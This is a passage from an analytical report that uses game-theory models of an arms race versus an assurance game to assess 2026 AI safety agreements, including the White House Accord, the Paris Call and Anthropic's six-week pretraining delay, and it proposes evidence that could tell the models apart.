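The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, but it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

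The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Even a rule that made every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk in the model only from 75 to about 54 per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* accepts that audits could reduce risk through better safety work.

The accord closely resembles what laboratory players most often did when they didn't know the threshold, which was to supply only the cheap units of effort. Audits and monitoring are fairly cheap for companies of this size and help a company avoid embarrassing accidents of its own, while delay is costly. Yet developers in an arms race would also accept audits and refuse to slow down, and the White House did not want a slowdown. The accord is therefore better evidence of what the companies and the president could all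 accept than of which game the companies are in.

It may still lead to stronger coordination. Auditors with access to a company's training could later check whether it was keeping to an agreed limit on the speed of development, and regular meetings give rivals a place to agree on one. This could be enough to get companies to slow down in an assurance game, but in an arms race they would keep racing even though auditors could detect it.

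Events on the day of the signing show why the companies find it hard to slow down. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent. Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Postponing the sale may protect OpenAI from some shareholder pressure but does not slow its research.

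### Agreements between states

Cooperation between governments has gone less far. The United States and China agreed on their incident hotline during Xi Jinping's state visit in September. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected calls for cooperation despite the progress at the summit. A hotline helps in a crisis that both sides want to end, but it does little to give either side the confidence it needs to hold back.

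Some campaigners want governments to go much further. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. If enough voters joined, a government might lose more by racing than by holding back, but only in countries where voters can punish their government.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

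The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. A trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's would need at least one of the two countries as a founding member. The leading developers are based in those countries and the United States controls access to many of the chips, whereas France and Canada have much less to withhold.

Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, although it also asked for outside evaluation. Their absence from Paris is a small puzzle for the simplest version of the arms-race model, in which everyone makes empty promises because doing so has no downside. Signing must have had some downside, perhaps a political one in Washington or a fear that European governments would later turn the promises into law. Whatever the reason, a company's signature depends partly on who is asking, so a list of signatories is not a reliable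 list of developers willing to slow down.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

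Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, while the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days would be only about 3 per cent. The two figures are compatible because Amodei measures how long one stage of the work stops, while the forecasters estimate how much later the dangerous result arrives. The forecasters' measure is more relevant to the models in this report, since a rival gains from a delay only to the extent that Anthropic's progress slows.

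The delay also benefits Anthropic. A rival that stole its weights could catch up at once, so a company that cared only about winning would spend some time on security. Other steps may have been bigger sacrifices. RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic continues these measures for a year while rivals keep their old pace, they will be much harder to explain as self-interest.

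Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such measures to compete for staff, and calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts recruits. His more serious objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so pushes its rivals to develop faster. He also considers even the "top" that Amodei describes far from safe enough. The race to the top helps only if it improves safety by more than the extra speed increases the danger, and nobody has measured either effect.

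### Who gains from a slowdown

Fudenberg and Koh cite two critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, for the view that intervention could mainly protect established companies. Karpf accepts that competition is pushing companies towards the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly under a plan from the head of the company that is currently winning. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture".

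As the example of the laggard shows, the leader stands to gain from a limit that keeps everyone in their present order, but its fears may still be sincere. If a developer worries about a catastrophe and also expects to profit from regulation, it has two reasons to support the same law, and outsiders can't tell from its public statements which is stronger.

The contents of a proposal are better evidence. Fixed costs such as licences and compulsory audits burden small companies most and so protect large ones. A waiting period before companies can use a new frontier model to help build its successor mainly slows the leaders and gives the others time to catch up. Amodei has proposed both kinds of rule. Mowshowitz reports with approval that Amodei also opposes using federal legislation to weaken companies' existing liability for harm or to stop states from passing stricter safety laws in most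 areas. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to keep that liability, but it might still prefer strict rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't.

Karpf's concern applies even if Amodei's motives are good. A company that helps write the limit can set it at a speed that suits its own plans. This is a reason to have governments and outside experts set the limit, but it doesn't affect whether a limit is needed.

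### Evidence that would separate the models

Most of the record from 2026 fits more than one model.

| Event | What the participants gave up | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | No speed | All four models |
| Company leaders support a slowdown | No speed | Arms race, assurance game, uncertain threshold, protection of incumbents |
| White House Accord | The cost of audits | Arms race, uncertain threshold, assurance game without enough trust |
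| Paris Call | Some testing and disclosure | The same as for the accord |
| Anthropic's delay | Six weeks of pre-training, or two to three days of overall progress | Arms race with a cheap delay, or a first move in an assurance game |

The model with a known threshold fits events worst, because neither the accord nor the Paris Call specifies a capability level at which everyone will stop or a total amount of delay.

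A conditional offer would be a better test. Suppose a company publicly promised to cut its capability research by half for six months if three named rivals did the same and evaluators confirmed it. In an assurance game, the rivals should accept and keep to the deal even without penalties for breaking it. In an arms race, they should refuse, demand such penalties, or accept and look for ways around the deal. If a rival accepted in principle and then spent months negotiating the details, the company would learn little, since developers in either game might do that.

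Better verification would also have different effects under the two models. If evaluators showed every company that its rivals had slowed down, restraint would spread in an assurance game, but in an arms race without repeated play, at least one company would take the opportunity to speed up. This would work as a test only if the evaluators reported on speed as well as safety, which the accord doesn't require.

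Research could supply a third kind of evidence by narrowing the estimates of where the danger begins. If uncertainty about the threshold is the main obstacle, much better estimates should lead to more ambitious agreements even if the prize and the penalties stay the same. If companies accepted the new estimates and continued at full speed, rivalry would be the better explanation. If they disputed the estimates, the result would show only that the range had not narrowed for the people making the decisions.

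Anthropic's next choice will also be informative. The company expects to begin pre-training in January 2027 at the earliest. If its security and alignment still fall short of its own standard by then and its rivals have not slowed down, another postponement would be hard to reconcile with an arms race, because Anthropic would lose more ground with less hope that its rivals would follow its example. Starting on schedule would be less informative, because Anthropic might have met its standard or might have decided that it could not risk waiting any longer, and only evaluators inside the company could tell which.
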